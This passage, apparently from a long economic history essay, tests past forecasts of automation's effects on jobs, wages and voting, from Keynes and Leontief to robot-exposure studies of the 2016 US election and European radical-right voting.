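Hunt and Hunt's forecast was the closest. Applying Acemoglu and Restrepo's later US estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot to the 40,000 robots of 1990 gives about 130,000 jobs, well inside Hunt and Hunt's range of 100,000 to 200,000. This was partly luck, because they expected too many robots but counted only the workers whose tasks a robot took over, while the later estimate also includes losses at suppliers and local shops. Oxford Economics' forecast will probably prove too high by a factor of two or more. Ayres and Miller were much too early in predicting that operatives would disappear, but they were right that the transition would be mild nationally and might not be locally.

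The local losses were severe because robots went mainly to a few industries that are concentrated in certain places. From 1990 to 2007 the country added roughly one robot per thousand workers. A zone with 100,000 workers that added five per thousand would have had 500 new robots. At 5.6 jobs lost per robot, it would have lost 2,800 jobs, nearly 3 percent of its total. A zone of the same size without car or metal factories might have lost none and still benefited from cheaper cars.

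Poorer areas may also lose more jobs for each robot. Oxford Economics estimates that an additional robot eliminates 2.2 jobs in lower-income regions and 1.3 in higher-income ones, according to Logistics Manager's *Robot rate of adoption accelerates*. Layoff figures can leave out much of this loss. If a car plant stops replacing painters who retire, nobody is laid off, but a 19-year-old in town who would once have worked there has to take a lower-paying job or move away.

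## Forecasts of mass unemployment, from the 1930s to the 2020s

Robots eliminated thousands of jobs in some car-making towns but barely changed the national unemployment rate. Other forecasters have predicted that the national rate would rise and stay high because machines would leave too little work for people. The US government has measured unemployment every month since 1940, so these forecasts are easier to check than most if they specify a date.

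### Keynes and the Depression

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes wrote "We are being afflicted with a new disease", meaning technological unemployment, but he called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He was optimistic about the long run, and thought that in a hundred years people in rich countries might need to work only fifteen hours a week. Even so, people often quote him as a pessimist about machines, and Pessimists Archive includes the "new disease" line in its history of automation scares.

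Keynes was right that working hours would fall. Mokyr and colleagues cite figures showing that annual hours per worker in the rich western economies fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998, or from 57 hours a week to 29 when spread over 52 weeks. His forecast was plausible at the time. The American manufacturing week had shrunk from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and a straight line through those two points reaches about 25 hours by 2015. But hours fell more slowly. At the average rate of decline from 1870 to 1998, the fifteen-hour week would arrive in about 2120, some ninety years later than he forecast.

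Others in the 1930s thought technological unemployment was permanent. In 1935, according to Mokyr and colleagues, the labor economist Ewan Clague expected machines to put people out of work faster than employers could rehire them, and technological unemployment to stay high. About a fifth of American workers were unemployed that year, but by 1944 the rate was 1.2 percent. Clague ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics from 1946 to 1965, and the figures it published in those two decades contradicted his forecast. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Labor Department, had a better explanation in 1939, when she wrote that unemployment "has little to do with machines" and blamed the price system for failing to create new jobs.

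### From automatic factories to the end of work

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote to the car workers' union leader Walter Reuther in 1949 that automatic factories would bring a critical situation in about ten to twenty years. ITIF's *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future* quotes his 1950 prediction of unemployment so bad that "the depression of the thirties will seem a pleasant joke". Unemployment was 5.5 percent in 1959 and 3.5 percent in 1969.

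In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution told President Johnson that "a new era of production has begun". Most of the signers were academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, although ITIF describes them as business leaders. They argued that computers and self-regulating machines could produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labor. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income "as a matter of right". Their memorandum gave no date for its forecast, so anyone checking it has to choose one.

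A commission that Congress set up to study automation took a calmer view, concluding in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It argued that machines displaced particular workers, but that total demand for goods and services mostly determined how many people were out of work and for how long. The commission did not expect the pace of technical progress to change sharply over the next decade, and it didn't. If anything, productivity growth slowed after 1973.

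In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would soon be capable of any human work, but he did not forecast mass unemployment. In 1966 he complained that automation was a bogeyman that distracted people from real problems. He was far too optimistic about the technology, but he was right about jobs.

The economist Wassily Leontief argued in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (1979) that machines could reduce the total demand for labor. In 1983 he predicted that "over the next 30-40 years many people will be displaced" and that unemployment would be massive. He compared workers to the horses that farmers got rid of when tractors arrived, though he noted that horses, unlike workers, don't vote.

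Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) gave the most extreme figure, approvingly citing a union leader's prediction that within thirty years as little as 2 percent of the world's labor force would be needed to produce all the goods people wanted. When that period ended in 2025, about a quarter of the world's workers were still farming and nearly another quarter worked in industry, so the figure was too low by a factor of more than twenty.

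The table lists each forecast with US figures for the date it implies. For comparison, in 1949 unemployment was 5.9 percent and about 55 percent of people aged 16 and over had a job.

| Forecast | Year checked | Unemployment | People 16 and over with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1949: a crisis in 10 to 20 years | 1969 | 3.5% | 58% |
| Triple Revolution, 1964: no date | 1974 | 5.6% | 58% |
| Automation commission, 1966: no sharp break for a decade | 1976 | 7.7% | 57% |
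| Simon, 1965: machines capable of any work in 20 years | 1985 | 7.2% | 60% |
| Leontief, 1983: massive unemployment over 30 to 40 years | 2023 | 3.6% | 60% |
| Rifkin, 1995: 2% of workers enough within 30 years | 2025 | About 4% | About 60% |

The commission made the best of the six forecasts, yet unemployment was higher at its date than at any of the others', because the country was recovering from a deep recession. A single year's unemployment rate is therefore a poor test of a forecast about automation. The long-term trend is better evidence, and over more than seventy years of automation the share of people with jobs rose, largely because women took paid work.

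Recessions also help explain why people made these forecasts when they did. Keynes and Clague wrote during the Depression, and Wiener during the 1949 recession. The 1964 memorandum followed two recessions in quick succession. In 1982, when US unemployment passed 10 percent, Leontief wrote that it was rising from one business cycle to the next. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that the rate has since fallen to 5.5 percent or lower several times. These forecasters seem to have mistaken cyclical rises in unemployment for a long-term trend.

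### Office clerks and the first computers

Forecasts about one large group of workers can be tested more precisely than forecasts about the national unemployment rate. When companies first bought computers for office work, people often predicted that the machines would displace huge numbers of clerks. *Impact of new electronic technology* (Riche, 1982) reports that the number of American clerical workers instead grew from about 10 million in 1960 to over 18 million in 1980, and their share of all employment rose from 15 to 19 percent.

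Riche, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gave two reasons why computers had not reduced clerical employment. The volume of ordinary paperwork grew faster than computers eliminated jobs, and computers made it affordable to produce reports that managers had wanted but could not justify paying for. Running the computers also required keypunch operators and tape librarians, who were clerical workers themselves.

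Clerical employment fell between 1981 and 1982, its first real decline in 25 years, just as word processors and small computers were arriving in offices. This was also during the worst recession since the 1930s, so nobody could be sure whether the technology or the recession had caused the decline.

### Leontief and Duchin's model

Leontief and his colleague Faye Duchin tried to answer the question with a model, first in a 1984 report and then in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986). They used input-output analysis, the method for which Leontief had won the Nobel prize in economics. It starts with a table of what each industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar's worth of output. In matrix form, the core of the calculation is

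total output = (I − A)⁻¹ × final demand

jobs = labor per unit of output × total output

*A* is the table of purchases between industries, *I* is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number 1), and final demand is what households, governments and other final buyers want. The inverse adds up the whole chain of purchases, in which an insurer buys computers, the computer maker buys chips and insurance, and so on.

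Suppose households buy $100 million of insurance. Each $1 million of insurance takes 10 clerks and $100,000 of office equipment, and each $1 million of equipment takes 5 workers to make. Ignoring further rounds of purchases, this employs 1,000 clerks and 50 equipment workers, or 1,050 people. Now insurers automate, so each $1 million of insurance takes only 6 clerks but $200,000 of equipment. Employment falls by a third, to 600 clerks and 100 equipment workers. But if households also buy 50 percent more insurance, there are 900 clerks and 150 equipment workers, and total employment is back at 1,050.

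The example shows that the method is good at counting the jobs automation creates at equipment makers, but that its results depend on two inputs it cannot supply. Leontief and Duchin took final demand mostly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections and used their own judgment to estimate the effect of computers on labor.

Hunt and Hunt, the two economists whose robot forecast had done well, examined those judgments in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (1986). For typists, Leontief and Duchin assumed that a word processor saved 80 percent of typing time and that 70 percent of typists would have one by 1990. Under the employment formula (*a* = 0.8, *d* = 0.7), machines would take over 56 percent of typists' work, and typing would have to increase by 127 percent to keep them all employed. The 80 percent matches a trade magazine's claim that word processors raised output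 by 500 to 1,000 percent. Other evidence that Leontief and Duchin cited showed savings of up to 50 percent in a Wall Street law firm and 20 percent in a research organization.

Leontief and Duchin ran four scenarios. One froze technology at its 1980 level, two introduced computers at different speeds, and the fourth adjusted the faster of these to fit the available labor force. Compared with frozen technology, fast computerization reduced the number of workers needed in 2000 by more than 20 million, or 11.7 percent. Employment in the fast scenario still grew by 76 percent between 1978 and 2000, and the scenario required more workers than the country was expected to have. For the fourth scenario, they therefore cut final demand in 2000 by 17.8 percent so that the number of jobs matched the number of workers.

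They therefore assumed full employment, as the Bureau does in its projections. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1984), in *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, called the work a major advance and reported its conclusion that significant unemployment was unlikely before the end of the century, provided workers could move into the growing occupations. The conclusion was correct, but the fourth scenario could not have shown significant unemployment because it assumed full employment.

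### Where the clerical forecast went wrong

This table tests the fourth scenario's projections for individual occupations against changes in the government's household survey. The actual changes for occupations start in 1983 because the survey's list of occupations changed that year. Clerical workers include cashiers in both columns.

| Occupation | Forecast, 1982–95 | Actual, to 1995 |
|---|---|---|
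| All workers | +34% | +26% |
| Clerical workers | −1% | About +15% |
| Managers | +11% | More than +50% |
| Farmers and farm workers | +46% | About level |

The farm forecast looks absurd. Hunt and Hunt explain that it arose because Leontief and Duchin wanted to isolate the effect of computers, so they allowed no other source of productivity growth. Americans would eat more, computers would do little farm work, and the only way to grow the extra food in the model was to hire more people. The same assumption inflated the figures for service workers and for total employment. Although the model is famous for predicting job losses, its fast scenario had employment rising by 76 percent from 1978 to 2000, far more than the actual 43 percent.

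For clerks, the forecast instead overestimated job losses because Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would create no lasting new work. Hunt and Hunt called this assumption untenable. When a redraft takes minutes instead of an afternoon, people ask for more redrafts, send more form letters and update their reports more often. Riche had already seen this happen with the first computers. A business with only one secretary also would not dismiss that secretary because typing took less time.

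But the forecast did best on secretaries and typists, where its assumptions looked worst. Leontief and Duchin projected a 7 percent decline by 1995, which was too mild. The number of secretaries, typists and stenographers fell by roughly a third, from about 4.9 million in 1983 to about 3.3 million in 2000. One likely reason is that managers began typing their own letters, which a model based on secretaries' typing speed would miss. Growth in other clerical occupations more than offset the decline.

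Leontief and Duchin's forecast for the clerical share of employment was also partly right. In their fast scenario, the share fell from 17.8 percent in 1978 to 11.4 percent in 2000. It did fall, but only to about 16 percent, less than a third of the projected decline. It kept falling after 2000. Upjohn Institute's *Employers ask more of office and administrative support workers* later put office and administrative jobs, which do not include cashiers, at about 13 percent of employment. The Bureau's newest projections imply about 19 million of these jobs in 2025, or about 11 percent, which is close to the share forecast for 2000. The share fell partly because other kinds of work grew and partly because the number of office and administrative jobs dropped by about 4 million after 2000.

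The Bureau's projection for clerical jobs in the 1980s was too high, but it was closer than Leontief and Duchin's, which was too low. The Bureau expected clerical jobs to grow slightly more slowly than total employment, which it projected would rise by 28 percent from 1982 to 1995. Hunt and Hunt noticed that the occupations the Bureau expected to shrink relative to others were mainly back-office ones, such as data entry and filing, while those involving customers held up. This distinction was a good guide for decades.

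In 1984, a Georgia Tech team led by J. David Roessner made a bleaker forecast for banking and insurance. The team expected speech recognition, optical scanning and AI to transform clerical work in the 1990s, and projected that between 1980 and 2000 the number of clerks would fall by 22 percent at insurers and 10 percent at banks. They identified the right technologies, but software could not understand ordinary letters and phone calls well enough to handle them until the 2020s.

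### The World Economic Forum's surveys

The World Economic Forum, which organizes the annual Davos meeting, asks large employers every few years how many jobs they expect to add and cut. Three of its deadlines have passed:

| Edition of *The Future of Jobs* | Deadline | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 7.1 million | 2 million | −5.1 million |
| 2018 | 2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
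| 2020 | 2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |

The figures are not comparable because the 2016 edition covered 15 economies, while the later ones extrapolated from the survey answers to a much larger workforce. The expected net change became negative again in 2023 (−14 million by 2027) and positive in 2025 (+78 million by 2030). Changes in method and in employers' mood probably account for much of these reversals, since technology did not change direction three times in nine years.

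Nobody can say whether 75 million jobs disappeared by 2022. No statistical office records why a job ended, and many countries barely track informal work. In the US private sector alone, normal turnover eliminates about 7 million jobs a quarter at workplaces that shrink or close, which adds up to 75 million in less than three years. The Forum must have meant a narrower category of job loss, but nobody counts it separately. The net figures are no easier to check, because the pandemic eliminated and restored far more jobs between 2020 and 2022 than any of these forecasts involved.

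One forecast in the surveys can be checked against later editions. In 2018 employers said machines did 29 percent of task hours and would do 42 percent by 2022. The survey for the 2023 edition, which began in late 2022, put the share at 34 percent. Although employers decide what to automate, they overestimated how fast they would do it, expecting an increase of 13 percentage points and reporting one of 5. In 2020 they expected machines to do 47 percent by 2025, but the Forum then changed the question to allow for tasks that people and machines do together, so that forecast cannot be compared directly with later results.

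The surveys were better at ranking jobs by risk and, like the Bureau's projections, were a reasonable guide to which ones were in trouble. Each edition listed office and administrative roles among those expected to decline most, and the 2016 edition forecast that they would account for about two-thirds of all jobs lost.

### Why total employment held up

*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs* (Autor, 2015) reports that agriculture employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and only 2 percent in 2000. A forecaster in 1900 who knew only about this decline might well have predicted mass unemployment, because they could not have known what work later generations would do instead.

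Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, name factory and clerical work among the new jobs that kept up the demand for labor while farms were mechanizing. The office jobs that Leontief and Duchin expected computers to eliminate were therefore largely a product of earlier technological change. Autor, Mindell and Reynolds (2020), in *2020 Final Report*, written for an MIT task force, estimate that over 60 percent of 2018 jobs did not yet exist in 1940. Some of these are new titles for old work, but much of the work, such as maintaining software, could not have existed in 1940.

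Growing demand also offset the losses. In *The Automation Hysteria* (1966), the economist George Terborgh argued that the pessimists all wrongly assumed production would outrun people's capacity to consume. The same criticism applies to Keynes. Americans could probably work far fewer hours if they were content with the houses and medicine of 1930.

Autor and Salomons, in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing*, used four decades of data from rich countries to measure whether job gains elsewhere offset the jobs lost in industries that became more productive. When an industry became more productive, it employed fewer people. But its customers in other industries could buy its products more cheaply and expand, and higher incomes raised spending throughout the economy. The resulting job gains more than made up for the losses.

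None of this happens automatically or on schedule, and it depends partly on government policy. US unemployment fell from 14.6 percent in 1940 to 1.2 percent in 1944 because the government was buying ships and aircraft and drafting millions of men, even though factories were no less automated. After the memorandum of 1964, a large tax cut and then spending on the Vietnam War helped bring unemployment down from 5.2 to 3.5 percent in five years. Unemployment rose in 1982 after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to stop inflation. The 1966 commission understood this best because it emphasized demand. Changes in demand, rather than technology, explain both the low unemployment of the late 1960s and the high unemployment of the mid-1970s.

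Policy works on total spending, however, so it can't guarantee that the new jobs suit the people who lost the old ones. It also works only if there is still work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Such work existed in every case here where a forecast failed.

### What the unemployment rate leaves out

The official unemployment rate leaves out people without jobs who are not looking for work. In the mid-1950s about 97 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 had a job or were looking for one, and by 2025 the figure was about 89 percent. There are roughly 65 million men of that age, so a fall of 8 percentage points amounts to about 5 million men. If all of them counted as unemployed, the national rate in 2025 would have been about 7 percent rather than a little over 4, still far below Depression levels. Total employment held up partly because the share of women of the same age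 who were working or looking for work roughly doubled.

Wages are the other weak point in the optimists' case. Autor and colleagues found that less-educated workers' pay had fallen since 1980. A lecture published by the International Economic Association (IEA 2025) shows that labor's share of income fell between 1980 and 2020 in manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade, and lists computer-based automation as one possible cause. Autor and Salomons found that when automation reduced labor's share in an industry, other industries did not offset the decline, although they did offset job losses. The extra leisure Keynes hoped for was also uneven, and less-educated Americans probably did not choose all of theirs. Mokyr and colleagues cite research showing that Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, while college graduates gained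 less than one.

Schneider and Vipond think economists have drawn too comforting a lesson from history. They cite evidence that many of the new jobs of recent decades are badly paid and insecure, and that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the growth in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2016. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that from 1947 to 1987, new tasks raised the demand for labor about as much as automation reduced it, by roughly half a percent a year each. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.7 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only half as much. They inferred these effects from changes in labor's share of income rather than by counting tasks directly, so the exact figures are uncertain.

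The evidence that automation did much of the damage is stronger for wages than for men's labor force participation. Men's participation has been falling since the 1950s, through periods of fast and slow automation, and it fell less in several other rich countries that used the same machines. Chinese imports, disability benefits and criminal records all contributed to the decline in the United States. Weak unions and a low minimum wage made the damage to wages worse.

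Leontief deserves some credit. His forecast of unemployment was wrong, but he also wrote in 1983 that the new machines would "not benefit everyone equally" and asked who would get the income. His example was an Iowa farm family that worked far fewer hours than fifty years earlier and lived much better because it owned the machines. Conversable Economist notes that the example leaves out the family's neighbors, roughly nine in ten of whom had left farming by then. Most of them found other work, but they did not share in owning the farm machines.

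## How workers hit by automation and trade voted

The unemployment rate barely reflects workers whose pay falls or who stop looking for work, but these workers can still vote. Forecasters have long predicted that people who lose work to machines will turn against the technology. This prediction combines two claims, that the losses will have political effects and that people will blame the technology for them.

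### Luddites and threshing machines

The prediction draws on English history. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) recount in *Political machinery* that sawyers burned down a steam-powered sawmill in Limehouse in 1768, claiming it had taken their work. The government later sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808, and the machines kept spreading.

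The best evidence that machines caused riots comes from the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32, which involved more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched newspapers and farm surveys for mentions of threshing machines, which separate grain from chaff. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a machine, compared with 13.6 percent of parishes without one.

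Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared riots, and other differences between parishes may have mattered. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots after 1830, but no more unrest before then. The direction of this estimate is more convincing than its size, which is hard to believe. The estimate implies about 6.5 extra riots per machine, or 3,900 riots for the roughly 600 machines on record, which is more than the total number of riots.

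Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to control for Irish migration, so Mokyr and colleagues could still be right that migration angered the rioters as much as the machines did. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where laborers could more easily find other work.

### Yang's warning about truck drivers

In 2018 Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, told the New York Times that self-driving vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work, and that this alone would be enough to cause riots. He said nearly all of these drivers were men and most had no college degree.

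Yang's prediction of unrest depends on job losses that have not happened, as only a few dozen autonomous trucks are in service. If he meant the next few years, he was wrong about the timing, but nobody can yet judge whether he was right about the unrest.

### Robots and the 2016 election

Factory workers did lose jobs to robots, and researchers can check how the places where they lived voted. Frey, who co-wrote the 47 percent estimate, worked with Berger and Chen to compare voting in 3,108 US counties. They tested whether the Republican share of the two-party vote rose more from 2012 to 2016 where robots had spread faster. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, they estimated the spread of robots from each area's mix of industries.

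Frey and colleagues compared a county at the 75th percentile for new robots with one at the 25th. The Republican share of the vote rose by 1.3 percentage points more in the county with more new robots. That gap shrinks to about 0.4 points after allowing for education, race, Chinese imports and differences between states. Frey and colleagues preferred a third estimate of about 0.9 points, which used each area's industries in 1980 to avoid confusing the effects of robots with those of recent local problems. The average county moved 5.9 points toward the Republicans, so robots explain a small part of the change on any of these estimates.

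A small effect can still decide a close election. Frey and colleagues calculated what would have happened if robot exposure had grown by 95 percent less between 2011 and 2015. Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, by 278 electoral votes to 260. The last column of this table repeats the calculation with the smaller estimate, the one that gave a gap of 0.4 points:

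| State | Actual result | Few new robots, preferred estimate | Few new robots, smaller estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Trump by 0.2% | Clinton by 3.8% | Clinton by 1.4% |
| Wisconsin | Trump by 0.8% | Clinton by 0.3% | Trump by 0.3% |
| Pennsylvania | Trump by 0.7% | Clinton by 0.01% | Trump by 0.4% |

With the smaller estimate, Clinton gains only Michigan, and Donald Trump still wins with 290 electoral votes. With the preferred estimate, she also wins Pennsylvania, but only by a hundredth of a percent. Frey and colleagues advise caution about this exercise, and there is much stronger evidence that robots increased Trump's vote than that they decided the election.

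### Chinese imports and American voters

Economists who had studied the China shock made a similar claim about trade. In an earlier note on the 2016 election, they estimated that Clinton would have won the same three states if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Both claims can be true, because in states this close, many different influences could each have been large enough to change the result.

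*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) is the fuller study of imports and covers elections from 2000 to 2016. It found that counties more exposed to trade moved toward the Republican candidate in presidential elections. In elections to Congress, exposed districts with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those where minorities formed the majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both kinds of district.

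The researchers call their evidence of this realignment "strong though not definitive". If they are right, a forecaster in 2000 who knew which factories would close could have predicted political trouble, but would also have needed to know each district's racial makeup and existing politics to predict which side would gain.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

European elections offer a better test in one respect, because voters can choose among more parties. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, studied 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They compared regions within the same country and election, and used robot adoption in other countries to reduce the influence of local conditions. When a region's exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between regions), the radical right's vote share rose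 by 1.8 percentage points, a large effect given that its average share was 5.7 percent.

Anelli and colleagues also tried to measure individuals' exposure to automation. A person's current job is a poor guide to this, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now have a job that looks safe from automation, such as cleaning a restaurant, or no job to score at all. The researchers instead used employment patterns from the early 1990s to predict what work each of about 100,000 survey respondents would once have done, given their age, sex, education and region. They then combined the automation risk of that work with the speed at which each respondent's country was adopting robots.

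In one study, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to automation raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points when exposure was based on Frey and Osborne's list of automation risks, a poor guide to which occupations would shrink. The effect was 1.3 points when exposure was based instead on workers' opinions in 1997 about what technology would do to jobs.

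The individual measure also relies on sex and education, and less-educated men may favor the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. Anelli and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for occupation, general values and views on gay rights, which reduced the larger estimate from 2.8 to about 2.1 points. Robots therefore probably changed some votes, but the number is uncertain.

In a later version of the research, the same authors found that people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three worked.

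Anelli and colleagues found that exposure moved voters away from the mainstream left and toward the protectionist right, even though parties promising redistribution might have expected to benefit. They suggest that tight government budgets had made promises of compensation less believable, and that unions, which once connected factory workers to left-wing parties, had weakened.

Some workers benefit from automation, and their votes also affect election results. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) describes British research that found workers who gained from new technology became more likely to vote and to support the governing party. In Germany, regions that adopted more robots or computers lost factory jobs but gained service jobs, whose holders tended to support mainstream parties. The German researchers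 think the gain in service jobs had the larger effect. The radical right can therefore gain support among workers who lose from automation while gaining little or none in the country as a whole.

### Why votes by area don't reveal motives

A county's vote shares can change even if no voter switches parties. In a hypothetical county, 1,000 people vote, 500 for each party. A factory then closes, and 60 of its former workers, all Democrats, are too discouraged to vote in the next election. If everyone else votes as before, the Republican share rises from 50 to 53 percent (500 ÷ 940). People moving away could have the same effect.

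The size of the American estimate also suggests that the workers who lost jobs can't account for all of it. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate, one more robot per thousand workers eliminates about 3.3 jobs. About as many adults vote as have jobs, so a thousand workers correspond to roughly a thousand voters. Frey and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the same robot adds 1.3 points to the Republican share, or 13 votes:

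3.3 jobs lost → 13 more Republican votes per 1,000

Even if every person who lost a job switched parties, at least nine of those votes would have to come from other people. Some could be relatives, shopkeepers with fewer customers, or workers who feared losing their own jobs. Or the estimate could be too high because it includes the effects of something other than robots.

Some evidence suggests that fear of losing out to automation influenced votes. *The "Losers of Automation"* (Im and colleagues, 2019) found in European survey data that a higher risk of automation was associated with more support for the radical right among people who said they were coping on their present income, and so still had something to lose. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the risk caused the vote.

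Individual data can also show harm that regional averages hide, as happened with factory workers hit by Chinese imports. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that individuals exposed to robot adoption showed signs of economic distress and political dissatisfaction that did not appear in the regional analysis.

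Researchers also disagree about whether economic or cultural grievances matter more, and many have tried to settle this by including both in one statistical model. Agnolin (2025), in *Essays on the Material Origins of Political Change*, warns that this can bias the result. If losing a job makes someone more hostile to immigrants, and that hostility changes their vote, a model that controls for hostility leaves out part of the job loss's effect and makes culture look more important than it was.

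### Experiments on attitudes to automation

If robots took people's jobs and changed their votes, news about automation might change their politics too. Experiments can test this by giving the news to some people, chosen at random, and then asking everyone the same questions.

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in the United States in which people read that automation threatened jobs more than trade or immigration did. In all three, reading this did not change people's views on trade and immigration or make them more likely to support retraining programs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Zhang concluded that economic anxiety "might not be the main driver for support for Donald Trump".

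That conclusion goes further than the experiments can support. Reading a paragraph in a survey could have no effect on people whose votes would change a great deal if their factory closed. The experiments are better evidence about the effect of warnings. Yang's campaign is weak evidence on the same question. He put automation at its center and left the race in February 2020, after winning about 3 percent of the vote in New Hampshire.

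Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, looked into why news of automation has so little effect. All 2,977 American participants read an article about a food company laying off a fifth of its staff, but only some versions said that machines would replace the workers. On average, mentioning automation made no difference to support for retraining, financial help, taxes on firms, tariffs or limits on immigration. Participants who read about machines worried more about American jobs, but not about their own. They were also more likely to think the company's decision was justified.

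Close to three-quarters of people who read about layoffs with no stated cause supported retraining and financial help for the workers. Support was no higher among those who read that a machine was responsible.

Magistro and colleagues showed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States different versions of a company's decision to automate. People were much more likely to call the decision fair if it made the product 20 to 50 percent cheaper, but information about costs and benefits hardly changed which government policies they wanted.

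### A study that did find effects

Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation in the next ten years. The average answer was 35 percent. Workers who saw no risk wanted an average income tax rate below 15 percent, while those certain they would lose their jobs wanted a rate of about a third.

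People who favor high taxes might also be more pessimistic by nature, so Golin and Rauh ran an experiment. They told half of the workers the average risk that people in their occupation had estimated in an earlier survey. Workers who learned of a risk at least 50 percentage points higher than their own guess raised their preferred tax rate by 4 points and more than doubled the basic income they wanted the government to pay. Workers who learned of a higher risk than they had guessed also became more likely to say they would join a union and to place themselves on the left, and less likely to say they would vote. They did not become more willing to retrain or change occupation.

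Golin and Rauh's result may differ from Ladreit's partly because they told workers about the risk to their own occupation. The effects came mostly from workers who had underestimated that risk. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang had also told people about their own chances of losing their jobs. The largest effects also came from an extreme gap between the news and the worker's guess. Workers face no consequences for saying they support a tax, so the effect on actual votes could be much smaller.

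Bad news about automation moved these workers to the left, but places with more robots moved to the right. The fall in the workers' intention to vote may partly explain the difference, since workers who want more redistribution but don't vote do not help the left. The explanations and remedies that politicians offered may also have contributed.

### Who got the blame

Trump barely mentioned technology in the 2016 campaign and promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing. Clinton was the only major candidate to acknowledge the problem of automation, but Nicole Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame?*, found only six mentions of it on her campaign website for the whole election. Wu thinks foreigners are a more convenient target for politicians than technology, because a wall or a tariff sounds like a simple remedy and few voters want to give up cash machines or computers. In a 2011 survey,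 only 7 percent of Americans thought more emphasis on technology would be a bad thing.

Wu found in a 2016 national survey that workers in occupations with a higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want limits on immigration, even after controlling for the usual explanations of such views. Wu concluded that workers were blaming foreigners for harm caused by automation.

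The argument is stronger for immigration than for trade, because Chinese imports seem to have eliminated about as many American jobs as robots did, and perhaps several times as many. Automation as a whole may well have eliminated more jobs than trade, since other machines and software also replaced workers, but a furniture worker who blamed China in 2016 was probably right.

Ladreit's experiment provides more direct evidence of misdirected blame. After reading about layoffs with no stated cause, participants who said they had once lost a job to robots or foreign competition were more likely than others to support tariffs and limits on immigration. This difference disappeared among participants who read that machines were responsible. The result concerns only a subgroup of participants, and an experiment described by Anelli and colleagues suggests the opposite effect. In that experiment, people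 chose to lay off more immigrants when a company was automating than when it was merely restructuring. Telling people that automation is responsible for layoffs can therefore fail to protect immigrants from blame, and may even make things worse for them.

Some people did blame technology. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of Americans without jobs in which 35 percent gave technology as a reason they were not working, slightly more than the 32 percent who mentioned jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58 percent of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can give to machines. But this dislike rarely became a demand that decided how people voted. Similarly, *Technological risk and policy preferences*, a European study from the Institute for the Future of Work, reports that workers with a higher measured risk of automation were no more likely to want the government to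 slow technology down.

The voting studies and the experiments can therefore both be right. Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less likely to have a permanent job and less satisfied with their government and with democracy. Such people can vote against the parties in power without knowing or caring whether robots or imports caused their problems. Forecasters were right that automation would have political effects, at least in the places and among the people it hurt most, but in the case of industrial robots they were mostly wrong that voters would turn against the machines.

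Truck drivers might react more like the farm laborers of 1830, who could see the threshing machine and knew which farmer had bought it. Job losses from robots were harder to see because robots spread over decades, factories were also losing work to imports, and many of the lost jobs were ones that employers never filled. A driver who lost a regular route to a driverless truck would know what had replaced him. The voting studies are therefore weak evidence against Yang's warning, although trucking firms could hide much of the loss by hiring fewer new drivers.

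## Predicted regulation of automation and the laws that followed

Votes affect automation only if they lead to rules that change what employers may do. Since the 1930s, American workers and politicians have called for limits on machinery, taxes on robots, bans on offshoring and a human aboard every heavy truck. Most of these proposals never took effect. Congress was more willing to fund retraining than to stop employers from displacing workers.

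### Limits on machinery in the 1930s

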